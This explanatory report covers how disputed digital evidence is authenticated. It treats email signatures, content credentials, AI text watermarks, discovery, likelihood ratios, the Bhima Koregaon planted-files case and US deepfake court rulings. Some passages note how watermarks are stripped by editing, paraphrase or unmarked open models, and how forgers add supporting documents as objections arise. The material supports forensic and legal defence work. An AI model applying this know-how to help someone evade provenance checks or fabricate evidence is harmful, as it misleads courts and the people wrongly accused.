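A failed check does not prove forgery. Mailing lists add footers, and company security systems insert warnings or rewrite links, any of which can break a signature. Domains also replace their keys, and once the old public key is gone from the directory, nobody can check emails signed with it unless someone saved the key. Some domains do not sign their mail. Undisputed emails from the supplier in the same week would show whether to expect a signature.

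Forwarding an email normally creates a new message that quotes the manager's words but omits the original header. Any new signature comes from the forwarder's domain. If the contractor forwarded the thread to a lawyer, a valid signature on the lawyer's copy would show only that the contractor's mail system had sent it. A screenshot or printout has no signature to check. The supplier should therefore ask for the original message file, or for the email forwarded as an attachment, which can preserve both header and signature.

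### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for signing the history of images and other media. A C2PA record, also called a Content Credential, can list the tool that made the file, the time and later edits. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) explain in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* that software checks a record by confirming that a hash in it matches the file and that the signer's certificate leads back to a trusted authority. Nobody can feasibly forge the signature without a signing key, although a thief or an insider might have one.

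A credential's meaning depends on who signed it. According to OpenAI, camera manufacturers and news organisations use the same standard as AI companies. A camera's signature on the contractor's photos of leaking panels would support their authenticity, whereas OpenAI's signature would show that the images came from its tools.

Even an AI company's signature does not prove that a file is fake. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that people use its model Claude to convert or edit existing files, and that the results can carry a mark too. If an honest contractor asked Claude to convert a real photo, the converted file might carry an Anthropic credential.

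OpenAI acknowledges that credentials can also be lost when a file is uploaded, resized, converted to another format or screenshotted. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva report that C2PA checks recognised 99.8 percent of unaltered items, but none after ordinary compression and cropping or after re-encoding by social platforms.

### Watermarks in AI output

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can remain after metadata is lost. OpenAI uses the SynthID watermark in its images and audio, and Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that Google uses it in most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

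Anthropic announced text watermarks for Claude in August 2026. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model often has several equally good choices for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey", and normally uses a random number to pick one. With the watermark, the pick depends on a secret key and the preceding words instead. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can test whether the choices in a passage fit the pattern. Longer passages give a clearer result because they contain more choices. The model has no choice when stating a fact such as the $48,000 on the invoice, so that figure cannot carry the pattern.

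OpenAI followed in October with a text watermarking system called textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the company's own results for a detector set to wrongly flag about 1 percent of unmarked text. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95 percent of passages twice as long. Detection fell to 17 percent after a quarter of the words changed. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

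| Mark | Where it appears | Who can check it | What can remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKIM signature | Email from domains that sign | Anyone with the original message and the public key | Forwarding, screenshots, added footers |
| Content Credential (C2PA) | Supported images from OpenAI and Claude, and photos from some cameras | Anyone with a C2PA tool | Screenshots, format changes, many uploads |
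| SynthID in OpenAI media | Supported images and audio | Anyone, through OpenAI's website | Cropping, compression, noise, very short clips |
| Claude text watermark | Text from supported models worldwide | Organisations that Anthropic approves | Heavy editing, paraphrase, translation by others, short text |
| OpenAI text watermark | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and text from customers who switch it on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves | Editing, translation, short text |

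The supplier's lawyer may therefore have no way to test the contractor's emails for a text watermark. Anthropic's examples of eligible organisations include regulators, police and researchers, but not courts or private litigants. An expert witness might qualify through a research organisation.

Even a positive result would not prove that an email was fabricated, because honest people also write emails with AI. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and contains nothing that identifies the user.

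The detector's result might change the odds of forgery only a little. Suppose that half of all forgers and a quarter of honest writers use a version of ChatGPT that adds the mark, and that each email is long enough for the 80 percent detection rate to apply. The detector would then flag about 41 percent of forged emails and 21 percent of genuine ones, so finding a mark would roughly double the odds of forgery. That factor of two is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is if the record is forged than if it is genuine. Finding no mark would lower the odds by only a quarter.

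### The EU's marking duty

These text watermarks arrived in 2026 because Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. The code is voluntary and offers companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to it.

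The duty does not cover much of what a business forger would write. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission's final guidelines exclude short outputs, translations and source code. According to the United Nations University, the code excludes text under 200 tokens. Most chat messages and many business emails are shorter than that. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that the Act also exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, though companies may still mark such text.

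A forger can also use AI that the duty does not cover. Complete open-source AI systems must comply, but Reed Smith says that open-source components, including standalone models, do not have to. Someone could run such a model on a private computer. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but OpenAI does so by default only in the EU, so an American contractor who used ChatGPT to write the manager's emails would probably leave no watermark.

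A party who suspects AI wrote a text but does not know which model was used currently has to test for each company's watermark separately. This should become somewhat easier, because providers must have a way for their watermark detection systems to work together by 2 February 2027, according to Reed Smith. Better detection would still not help with text that never had a watermark.

### A proposed formula for courts

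Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose turning provenance marks into a score that courts could use. An exhibit gets between 0 and 1 for each of three things: a valid C2PA signature (s), a watermark (w), and a cryptographic proof that a particular AI model produced it (a). For courts, the paper combines them as follows:

score = 1 − (1 − 0.6s) × (1 − 0.3w) × (1 − 0.1a)

It then divides the score by one minus the score and treats the result as a likelihood ratio, this time in favour of authenticity. An exhibit needs a ratio of at least 10 to satisfy Rule 901.

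No exhibit could reach a ratio of 10, because perfect marks on all three counts give a score of 0.748 and a ratio of about 3. If ordinary re-encoding has removed the signature, the highest possible ratio is about 0.6. Yet the paper reports that its combined system supports admission even after ordinary re-encoding, or after another AI model has remade the item.

Different weights could fix the arithmetic, but the formula would still count every mark in the exhibit's favour. An AI generator's watermark on a supposed photograph of the leaking panels should count against the photograph, but under the formula it would raise the score. A genuine photo from an ordinary camera that adds no marks would score zero, and a court using the formula would reject it. The formula makes more sense for openly AI-made material, where the dispute is about which system produced it.

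The threshold does not match American law either. Rule 901 contains no numerical ratio. A judge who began with even odds and applied a ratio of 10 would be 91 percent sure the exhibit was authentic, which is far more than the sufficiency standard requires. The paper does describe its thresholds as proposed defaults that each legal system would need to adjust.

Its experiments are more useful as a test of whether marks survive. They started with 12,000 AI-made images, audio clips and videos. The paper combined C2PA with three kinds of watermark. This system recognised 92.1 percent of items after ordinary re-encoding, 78.4 percent after another AI model had remade them, and 41.3 percent after deliberate attempts to remove the marks. Because every item was AI-made, these figures cannot show how likely an unmarked exhibit is to be genuine.

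The exact figures are also open to doubt, because the paper reports testing 2,000 items of each type at every level of tampering but describes a test set of only 2,400 items in total. It also describes the data as public but offers them only on request. The finding that C2PA performs far worse after re-encoding is easier to trust, since OpenAI and Anthropic also warn that ordinary handling can remove credentials.

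A party can use a provenance signature in court without any such formula. If the contractor's camera had signed the photos of the leaking panels, the contractor could rely on Rule 901(b)(9), or on a certificate under Rule 902(13), to explain how the camera signs its pictures and why the result is accurate. This would be good evidence that the camera produced those images and that nobody had changed them since, though the supplier could still argue that they showed someone else's roof.

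## How are records checked against each other and against outside sources?

A file's history cannot establish whether the event it describes took place, so an investigator can also work out what else would exist if it had, and look for it. A genuine agreement over the leaking panels would have left traces in phone records, mail servers and other people's files, and the contractor could not have written most of them.

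### Listing the events and their traces

The supplier's lawyer would start with a table of every event in the contractor's account, including any that the six exhibits leave out.

| Claimed event | Traces it should have left | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| The manager emails an offer on 3 March | A sent copy; delivery records on both mail servers | The supplier's IT department; the contractor's email provider |
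| The two speak at 2 p.m. on 4 March | Call records for both numbers; evidence of where the manager was | Both phone companies; anyone who was with the manager |
| The manager signs the agreement on 6 March | The message that carried the PDF; a log from any online signing service | The email providers; the signing service |
| The contractor sends the invoice on 9 March | The history of the entry in the accounting software; the copy that arrived | The software company; the supplier's accounts department |
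| The manager apologises by chat on 20 March | The messages on the manager's phone; a record of when they were sent | The manager; the chat service |
| Someone prices the new panels at $48,000 | A quote; notes of a site visit | A roofing firm or panel wholesaler |

No exhibit covers the event in the last row, but the $48,000 figure must have had a source. If a roofing firm first quoted that amount on 15 March, the contractor would have to explain how the manager offered exactly the same amount on 3 March.

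A reader can also use the dates to check the exhibits against one another. Suppose the invoice of 9 March allowed 30 days for payment. On 20 March, the manager would still have had 19 days left and no reason to apologise in the chat for paying late. The invoice and the chat could each look perfect, and the mistake would appear only when someone read them together.

The most useful traces are those that a real event nearly always leaves and a forger can't easily supply, such as a phone company's record of a call. A note from the manager to head office about the offer would be hard for the contractor to fake, but its absence would mean little, because many managers make promises without telling head office.

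### Getting records from the contractor

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern how parties to a federal lawsuit exchange evidence before trial. (A $48,000 contract claim would usually go to a state court, but most states have similar rules.) Rule 34 lets the supplier request electronic files and specify the format. The supplier should ask for native files in its first request, because a party does not normally have to produce the same file in a second format. If the supplier accepts PDFs of the emails, it may later have to persuade a judge that it needs the native files.

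Rule 34 also covers inspecting and testing a device. Judges don't order this routinely, and according to the official notes, the rule creates no general right of access to the other side's systems. The supplier would need a specific reason, such as a phone log with no call on 4 March. A judge who agreed might have a neutral examiner copy the contractor's phone and search it only for material about the panels. The contractor's lawyer could then remove confidential legal messages before the supplier saw the results.

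The judge must also weigh the burden of a request against what is at stake. With $48,000 in dispute, it makes sense to get the phone log first and ask for the phone only if the log gives a reason to.

A contractor who expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant files. If files are lost because the contractor didn't, and nothing can replace them, Rule 37(e) lets the judge order measures to repair the harm to the supplier. The judge can impose the harshest measures, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost files were unfavourable to the contractor, only after finding that the contractor meant to deprive the supplier of the evidence, so a contractor who carelessly traded in an old phone would not face them.

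### Getting records from outsiders

Ball advises lawyers to seek records from third parties. Under Rule 45, the supplier's lawyer can send a phone company a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, without asking the judge first. The company should send the log straight to the lawyer, not through the contractor. The lawyer should also look up the company's address independently, because a forger could put false contact details in the exhibits.

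The supplier has to notify the contractor before it serves the subpoena. A dishonest contractor who learns that the supplier is seeking the log could start claiming the call took place over an internet app. The supplier is therefore safer getting the contractor's sworn account of the call first, including which phones and numbers the two used.

Message content is harder to obtain. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, restricts providers from disclosing the content of people's communications to the government or private parties, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Snap and Meta have told the California Supreme Court that the Act blocks civil and criminal subpoenas for any message it covers unless an exception applies, as MLex's *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act* (2025) reports. In 2018 the same court held that the Act's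 consent exception extends to posts a user has made public, according to Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court*.

Courts may yet narrow the Act. In July 2024, the California Court of Appeal ruled that the Act's limits do not apply to Meta and Snap because the companies access and use their customers' information for their own business. The ruling came in the case of Adrian Pina, who was awaiting trial on a charge of murdering his brother. The California Supreme Court agreed that September to review the ruling, and the case was ready for argument by January 2025, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. A search in December 2026 found no decision. If the ruling survives, its reasoning could also help people seeking messages for civil lawsuits.

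The roofing supplier can work around much of the Act because both supposed correspondents are available. The manager can consent to a search of their own accounts, and a judge can order the contractor to download and hand over their own messages. The Act also lets providers give private parties records that contain no message content, such as times and account names. These may be all the supplier needs, because if no messages passed between the two chat accounts on 20 March, the screenshots are false regardless of their wording.

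The Act causes more trouble when the important messages belong to someone outside the case who refuses to help. Some chat services also encrypt messages so that the company cannot read them, and the text is then available only from the users' own devices and backups.

### Before the records expire

Custodians delete records on their own schedules, so the useful ones may be gone before a lawsuit begins. Federal regulations require American banks to keep records of account transactions for five years. Phone companies must keep billing details of toll calls for 18 months, but many calls on flat-rate plans may fall outside that rule. A small firm's mail server may keep delivery logs for only a few weeks.

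The supplier can write to a phone company and ask it to preserve the log, but a company outside the lawsuit generally has no duty to keep it until it receives a subpoena. Parties usually cannot send subpoenas until they have met to plan the exchange of evidence, so a supplier worried that the log will soon be deleted should ask the judge for permission to send one early.

When a custodian replies only "no records found", the lawyer needs to know why. The custodian may have the records for 4 March and see no call in them, which is evidence against the contractor, or may no longer have any records for March, which is not.

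### Aligning clocks and explaining mismatches

Computers often record times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), whereas people and phone bills use local time. On the US East Coast, a call at 2 p.m. on 4 March took place at 19:00 UTC. American clocks go forward on the second Sunday in March, so a chat message sent at 2 p.m. on 20 March would be recorded as 18:00 UTC. Someone who converted both to local time by subtracting five hours would put the message an hour too early. An examiner can find the error in a device's clock by comparing the time it recorded for an undisputed event, such as an email both sides accept, with the time recorded by an outside server.

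If the phone log still shows no call at 2 p.m., the investigator should list the innocent explanations and work out what record each would have left. If the manager called from the office, the log should show the supplier's main number. If the two used an internet app, their phones may hold a record of the call. If the calendar has the wrong hour, the log should show the call at another time that day. The investigator should believe an explanation if the expected record turns up. If the contractor offers three explanations in turn and none of the expected records exists, forgery becomes much more likely.

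Genuine records contain mistakes too. If an investigator compares 40 details in an honest contractor's records with outside sources, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of an innocent mismatch, there is a 55 percent chance of finding at least one. The fairest protection against mistaking such an error for fabrication is to decide in advance which traces matter most, and to report both the matches and the mismatches.

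### Putting numbers on the findings

A likelihood ratio measures how much a finding should change the odds that a claim is true. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 20 sets of records like the contractor's is forged, so the odds of forgery start at 1 to 19.

A detector then flags the recording of 4 March as fake. It catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine recordings, so a flag is nine times as likely if the records are forged as if they are genuine. Multiplying the starting odds by nine gives 9 to 19, or a 32 percent probability of forgery. The records are still probably genuine, because genuine sets were so much more common to begin with.

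The contractor replies that the other five records match the recording, and that each is three times as likely to exist if the agreement is real. These ratios can be multiplied only if the records are independent. In that case, they favour the contractor by 243 to 1 and cut the probability of forgery from 32 percent to about 0.2 percent. If one person could have made all five records, and would have done so to support the recording, the match is almost no evidence against forgery, and the probability stays near 32 percent.

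Now the phone company reports that its records for 4 March are complete and show no call. Suppose this would happen with 95 percent of forged recordings, since a forger might occasionally build on a real call, but with only 2 percent of genuine ones, for instance because the two people had used an app. Dividing 0.95 by 0.02 gives a likelihood ratio of 47.5. The table shows how each finding changes the starting odds, and what would happen if forgery were rarer.

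| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Probability of forgery, starting from 5% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the recording | 9 | 32% | 8% |
| Phone log shows no call | 47.5 | 71% | 32% |
| Both | 427.5 | 96% | 81% |

The log can also clear an honest contractor. Using the same figures, if the log did show the call, the probability of forgery would fall to about 2 percent, even with the detector's flag.

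Multiplying 9 by 47.5 assumes that the two findings are independent, meaning that a missing call makes a flag neither more nor less likely, among both forged and genuine sets. This could easily be false for genuine sets. A genuine call over an internet app would be missing from the phone company's log, and the app's compression might also confuse the detector. If the detector wrongly flagged half of all genuine app calls, and every genuine call missing from the log was an app call, the two findings together would give 82 percent, not 96.

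The result also depends heavily on how forgers behave and how long phone companies keep their logs. If half of all forgers built on a real call, the ratio for a missing call would be only 25, and finding the call in the log would be weak evidence against forgery. If instead there were an even chance that the phone company had already deleted the log, and its reply did not say whether it had, the ratio would fall to about 1.9. A 5 percent probability of forgery would then rise only to 9 percent.

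Real detectors add further uncertainty, as Ali's test on images shows. One open-source detector had a likelihood ratio of about 14 on the full set of 4,000 images but only about 7 on a subset of 400, because it wrongly flagged real photos twice as often in the subset. If the probability of forgery was 5 percent beforehand, a flag would raise it to 43 percent using the first ratio and 28 percent using the second. Requiring two of five checks to agree gave a ratio of about 46, close to that of the invented phone log. But that ratio is based on only four false alarms in 200 photos, and the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 percent.

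Jurors would not normally do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the true starting odds for a contract dispute. The arithmetic is mainly useful for deciding what evidence to look for. A phone log obtained with one subpoena could be far stronger evidence than a sixth record from the contractor's own files.

### When outside records mislead

Whether a source is independent depends on who is suspected of tampering. The supplier's mail server is a good check on a contractor who may have invented the email of 3 March. But if the manager sent the email and then regretted it, someone at the supplier could have deleted it from the server. An honest contractor would then want the delivery log from their own email provider, which neither side controls. Employees of a bank or phone company can also alter records, for a bribe or to help a friend, though they usually leave a trace in the company's access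 logs.

A record can also be genuine and correctly dated but have false contents. Suppose the contractor planned the fraud in March and entered the $48,000 invoice in online accounting software on the 9th. The software company could truthfully confirm the date but would not know whether the supplier owed the money. The contractor might also have emailed the manager on 5 March to "confirm" a promise that nobody had made. That email would be on the supplier's own server, and if the manager ignored it, it would look like an agreement that went unchallenged.

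An investigator has to ask what the custodian of a record observed. The phone company's equipment connected the call, so its log is direct evidence that a call took place, but the accounting software only stored what the contractor typed. To catch a false entry in the software, an investigator needs to check the underlying event, such as whether anyone had priced new panels by 9 March.

### Files planted on a real computer

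A hacker could put a copy of the contractor's email on the sales manager's laptop, where it would look like the supplier's own record. Defence lawyers say something similar happened to activists in India on a far larger scale.

On 31 December 2017, activists held a meeting called the Elgar Parishad in Pune, India. Violence broke out the next day at nearby Koregaon-Bhima, also known as Bhima Koregaon. Police said speeches at the meeting had caused the violence and Maoist insurgents had backed the meeting (Rediff, *Surendra Gadling Gets Bail In Elgar Parishad-Maoist Links Case*, 2026). They brought a case against at least 16 people, including lawyers, academics and the activist Rona Wilson. The National Investigation Agency (NIA) later took over the case. The evidence included letters on Wilson's laptop, which police had seized on 17 April 2018. Prosecutors accused him of joining a plot to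 assassinate the prime minister.

Wilson's lawyers hired Arsenal Consulting, a Massachusetts digital forensics company. In *Report I*, its president, Mark Spencer (2021), concluded that an attacker had controlled the laptop for just over 22 months before the seizure. On 13 June 2016, someone using the email account of Varavara Rao, another of the accused, repeatedly urged Wilson to open a document. Opening it helped install NetWire, a program that lets an outsider operate a computer remotely.

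That November, the attacker created a folder on the laptop and hid it. Spencer traced the ten letters that mattered most to the prosecution and found that NetWire had delivered all of them to this folder between March 2017 and 6 April 2018, 11 days before the police came. He found no sign that anyone had ever opened the letters on that computer. Windows normally gives a document an internal identifier when someone creates or first opens it, and none of the ten had one. Some of the letters were produced in Word 2010 or 2013, but Wilson's laptop had never had a version later than Word 2007.

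A second study, Spencer's *Report II* (2021), covered 24 more files and tied 22 of them to the same attacker. An antivirus program on the laptop had recorded which programs ran and when. It normally kept this history for about a week, but Spencer recovered older fragments from saved memory and unused disk space. One fragment, from 11 January 2018, shows the attacker trying to unpack a file without the quotation marks needed for the spaces in its name, then repeating the command with them.

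The planted files also seemed to confirm one another. One listed payments involving "Surendra", "Shoma", "Sudhir", "Anand" and "Rona", all first names of people among the accused. Nine of the ten letters were also on a thumb drive that police took from Wilson. According to Spencer, the attacker had copied them there on 14 March 2018. If so, the drive was not a second source. The Register (2021) reported that Arsenal later examined the computer of another of the accused, the lawyer Surendra Gadling, and found that NetWire had delivered 14 documents to a hidden folder there too. On Arsenal's account, the incriminating files on the two computers were not independent evidence, though investigators could reasonably have treated them as such.

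### The official response

The NIA called Arsenal's findings a "distortion of facts". According to ThePrint's *Bhima Koregaon suspect’s laptop was hacked to plant evidence, US firm claims*, the agency's spokesperson said that an accredited government laboratory in Pune had examined the devices and found no such malware. The agency added that other oral, documentary and technical evidence supported the incidents mentioned in the letters. It also said it was hard to understand why anyone would have compromised the laptop so long before the case began in January 2018.

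In court, the authorities mostly argued about procedure. In a June 2021 affidavit, the NIA wrote "I stoutly deny the Arsenal report" and said the accused could raise the issue at trial (Rediff, 2021). Maharashtra argued that Arsenal had no right to give an opinion without the court's permission and that Wilson had to show who was behind the tampering (Rediff, *US firm has no locus standi in Elgar case*, 2021). In the Bombay High Court, the NIA's lawyer also asked how the defence could send copies of the evidence to an American laboratory during the proceedings (The Hindu).

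The Pune laboratory's result is difficult to reconcile with Spencer's. He found five copies of NetWire on Wilson's laptop, two of which the laptop's ordinary antivirus program had already isolated. Wilson's lawyer Mihir Desai made a similar point in a statement published by Mainstream Weekly. The statement also quotes Jedidiah Crandall of Arizona State University, who reviewed Spencer's work and said it left no doubt that NetWire had delivered the documents. Arsenal's work and the statement both came from the defence's side, but Spencer writes that any competent examiner with the same copies of the laptop and thumb drive could repeat the main findings. In its published replies, the NIA does not offer another explanation for the delivery records he describes.

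Six of the ten letters arrived before the violence of 1 January 2018, which gives the NIA's point about timing some weight. But the letters concerned membership of a banned Maoist party as well as the violence, and someone who wanted to incriminate activists need not have had this case in mind. Spencer also linked the attacker to attempts against defendants in other Indian cases.

The letters' agreement with other evidence is weaker support for their authenticity than the agency claims. NetWire had recorded Wilson's keystrokes, emails and edits to documents, so whoever planted the letters could have included true details that would match other evidence even if the letters were fake. If NetWire delivered the letters and Wilson never opened them, their presence on his laptop is not evidence that he wrote or knew about them, whether or not he can name the attacker.

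The copy of the laptop that Spencer examined dates from October 2018, almost six months after the seizure, so its hash cannot rule out changes in between. His reports also contain at least one inconsistency. A table in the first report lists an attack as beginning on 20 April 2017 and ending on 19 April. This is almost certainly a typing error, because the letter delivered in that attack appeared on the laptop between the two clock times listed.

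No trial has tested either side's account. According to The Quint, when the Bombay High Court granted Gadling bail in May 2026, almost eight years after the first arrests, judges had still not framed formal charges and applications to drop the case were pending. Gadling was the last of the accused in custody. Stan Swamy, an 84-year-old priest, died in custody in July 2021 while awaiting trial. In the latest dispute, over bail conditions, a special court in Mumbai refused on 28 August to send four of the accused back to jail, Joshi reported in *Mumbai Court rejects NIA plea to cancel bail of four accused*.

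## What has happened in court when exhibits were said to be AI fakes?

No trial has tested the files on Rona Wilson's laptop, and American judges have seldom had to decide whether an exhibit is an AI fake. In most known cases of faked evidence, the forger had been careless or someone outside the dispute had no record of the supposed event. Parties who called evidence fake without a specific reason usually failed.

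### What federal judges have seen

In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center (FJC), which does research for the federal courts, asked federal trial and bankruptcy judges whether any litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The results appear in the May meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The FJC received 931 replies, a response rate of 45 percent, and only 15 judges had seen such a challenge. Over 2024 and 2025, ten had seen one, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. That makes 24 to 28 challenges in two years, assuming no two judges counted the same one.

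The survey measured how often people object to exhibits, which may be very different from how often people forge them. If parties had offered 1,000 AI fakes in those two years and their opponents had noticed 25, judges would have reported about 25 challenges. They would have reported the same number if opponents had noticed all of only 25 fakes, or if all 25 challenged exhibits had been genuine.

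The FJC also asked only federal judges, but state courts hear nearly all American divorce and custody disputes and most small contract claims. In those cases, people often have no lawyer, and the main evidence may be a text message or a photo on a phone. Because the FJC defined a deepfake as a fake image, video or audio recording, a judge who had seen a forged email had no reason to report it. Of the contractor's six records, only the recording would clearly have counted as a deepfake.

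The FJC was able to trace four cases from the details judges gave, and none contains a ruling on whether AI had made an exhibit. In *Freedman Normand Friedland LLP v. Cyrulnik*, a party's expert report attacking a video arrived too late, so the judge's 2023 order offers little guidance on how to settle such a dispute. In the second case, the parties argued about a zoomed-in clip of a video the judge had already admitted. The FJC found no record of a dispute in the third case's file. The fourth concerned an informant in Texas who had given prosecutors false evidence.

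There is no comparable count for state courts. Heaton, Cleary and Navin write in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* that AI-generated evidence is mainly a problem in cases where people represent themselves. They knew of no confirmed case in which a lawyer had knowingly submitted it. A lawyer can still unknowingly pass on a client's forgery, as Wright's and Ceglia's lawyers did before AI could help with forgery.

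### *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*

In a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, a judge found that a party had offered AI-generated video as real testimony, one of the first such findings in an American case. The plaintiffs, Ariel and Maridol Mendones, had no lawyer. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, a win without a trial, and Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that nine of their exhibits were AI-generated or altered. Berman, a lawyer who writes about electronic evidence, quotes her order at length.

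Two of the nine were videos that seemed to show a witness named Geri Haas testifying. Kolakowski compared them with a third video of Haas that the plaintiffs had submitted, which looked like a real conversation. In the suspect videos, the speaker had a different accent and different gestures, talked in a monotone and did not pause where people normally pause. The mouth movements did not match the words, and the footage seemed to loop.

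Other exhibits had simpler faults. A picture supposedly from a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. The plaintiffs swore that one set of messages came from Instagram and another from a Zoom group chat, but both had the same menu bar. The spacing and size of the lettering in the supposed Zoom chat also looked wrong.

At a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones said some witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not contact them. In July, Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits under oath. Mendones then declared that the videos involved AI, but said Haas had supplied them.

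Kolakowski did not believe this, partly because the metadata for one of the videos listed the recording device as an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Apple's own AI features need iOS 18 and a much newer phone. Berman compares this with *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center* (2021), in which an expert showed that an iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji that appeared in a harassing text message.

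The comparison is not quite fair to the Mendoneses, because Rossbach's phone could not have displayed the emoji, whereas anyone can make an AI video on a website or a computer without using Apple's features. Kolakowski also suspected that someone had edited the metadata, which contained odd entries such as a copyright claim, so it was not reliable evidence of which phone had made the file. But the metadata still hurt the plaintiffs, because it described a video filmed with a phone's rear camera, and they now said the video involved AI. Both could be true only if something else had happened, such as someone pointing the phone at a screen or altering real footage afterwards.

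Kolakowski made a firm finding of AI use for only two of the nine exhibits, the Haas videos. She said the messages were AI products or at least "materially altered", and she found that the doorbell picture had been altered but did not say that AI had done it. She remained suspicious of the other four exhibits but said the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

The plaintiffs disputed Kolakowski's provisional ruling but did not attend the hearing on 9 September 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). She dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again. They asked her to reconsider, and she refused. Jeffrey's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* counts that refusal as a second dismissal.

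These exhibits only partly fit the definition of a fabricated evidence chain. They came from the same people, supported the same request for judgment, and included a video that seemed genuine alongside the fakes. However, neither Berman nor eDiscovery Today describes a date, figure or event that recurs across the exhibits, which is how the contractor's six records support each other. The plaintiffs seem to have made little effort to match their fakes to each other. Having several exhibits also helped the judge, because she could compare the fake Haas with the real one and one set of messages with the other.

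Kolakowski also caught these fakes largely by looking at them, and that may not work for much longer. Heaton and colleagues call the Haas video "incredibly primitive" by current standards. CivAI, where Heaton works, made a more convincing version with a popular consumer AI model. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, has also warned that these fakes were crude, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. A better video of Haas might have given Kolakowski no reason for suspicion, and the defendants would then have needed to find Haas and ask her.

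### An innocent person indicted in Texas

The informant in the FJC's fourth case gave federal prosecutors false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had that case dismissed without explaining why, and the court file contains no ruling on whether the evidence was authentic. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice in a separate case, *United States v. Hernandez*. The details first came out in open court at the sentencing hearing on 21 January 2026.

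*A Confidential Informant's Deepfake Indicted An Innocent Person*, a Forbes article reposted by BitcoinEthereumNews, treats the evidence as a deepfake. The FJC says only that the evidence was false and does not describe how the informant made it. Ordinary editing or a staged conversation with an actor would also fit that description, so the use of AI is unproven even though the fabrication is proven.

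Authentication rules could not have prevented the indictment, because the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply to grand juries, which decide whether to indict in serious federal cases. Grand juries also hear the prosecution's evidence without the defence present, so investigators had to check the evidence themselves.

The Forbes article points out that the survey could not count fakes that fooled courts. The FJC learned of this fake only because a judge happened to mention it.

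### A clinic visit that never happened

The Kentucky custody dispute *Adams v. Anderson* comes closer to a fabricated chain than *Mendones* does. *Deepfake Photos Admitted* (Berman, 2026) describes the case, in which the parents of two children disagreed over how to divide the children's time. At a hearing on 30 July 2025, the mother testified that she had taken one child to an urgent care centre and left with medicine. She offered a photograph of the prescription bottle, and the judge admitted it.

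The father asked the clinic and the pharmacy for their records, and both told him they had none for that time. On 13 August he asked the judge to punish the mother, alleging that her testimony was false and that someone had altered the photograph or made it with AI. She denied it and filed more documents to prove the visit. He replied that these were fake too.

On 22 August the judge warned that the mother would go to jail if she had lied and the documents were false. Her lawyer then told the court that her testimony and the documents were "false or altered". The mother pleaded guilty to contempt and received 45 days in jail. The Kentucky Court of Appeals upheld the sentence in May 2026.

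The mother began with testimony and one photograph, and added documents when the father challenged them. Wright did the same on a much larger scale. If AI makes supporting documents quick to produce, a forger can wait for each objection and then create a document to answer it. This saves work and avoids creating records that might contradict something the opponent already holds. The pattern should make a judge more interested in when each document first appeared.

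None of the extra documents could help the mother once the clinic and the pharmacy had answered. The father took two weeks to get those answers and bring them to court. Most litigants will find this harder, because he had only one event to check and, as the child's parent, could probably request the medical records without a subpoena. Berman points out that even the father apparently had no such evidence when the judge admitted the photograph, and recommends starting these inquiries early.

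No court found that AI had made the photograph, though Berman's title calls it a deepfake. The father raised AI as one possibility, and the mother's admission covered false or altered documents of any kind. The judge could punish her without knowing which software she had used, if any.

Heaton and colleagues report that Judge Erica Yew of Santa Clara County, California, has described a hypothetical way for a forger to get around an outside check like this one. The forger could take a fake vehicle title to a county clerk, who might enter it in the official records without spotting the fraud. The forger could then get a certified copy, which Rule 902 allows a party to use without a witness.

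### Forged messages and false reports to police

A forged exhibit can do harm before a judge rules on it. Melissa Sims of Florida called 911 after finding her home damaged. Her former boyfriend told deputies that she had attacked him, and they arrested her for domestic battery, according to WFTV, an Orlando television station. A court ordered her not to contact him. Police later arrested her again over text messages he said she had sent. Sims says he forged them with AI.

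Sims says that phone-company records proved her right. WFTV reports that investigators later concluded only that the evidence might have been fabricated with AI. Heaton and colleagues report that prosecutors dropped the charges over the messages after eight months. The AI Incident Database lists a report that a jury cleared her in the domestic violence case. Her acquittal does not establish who wrote the messages or how.

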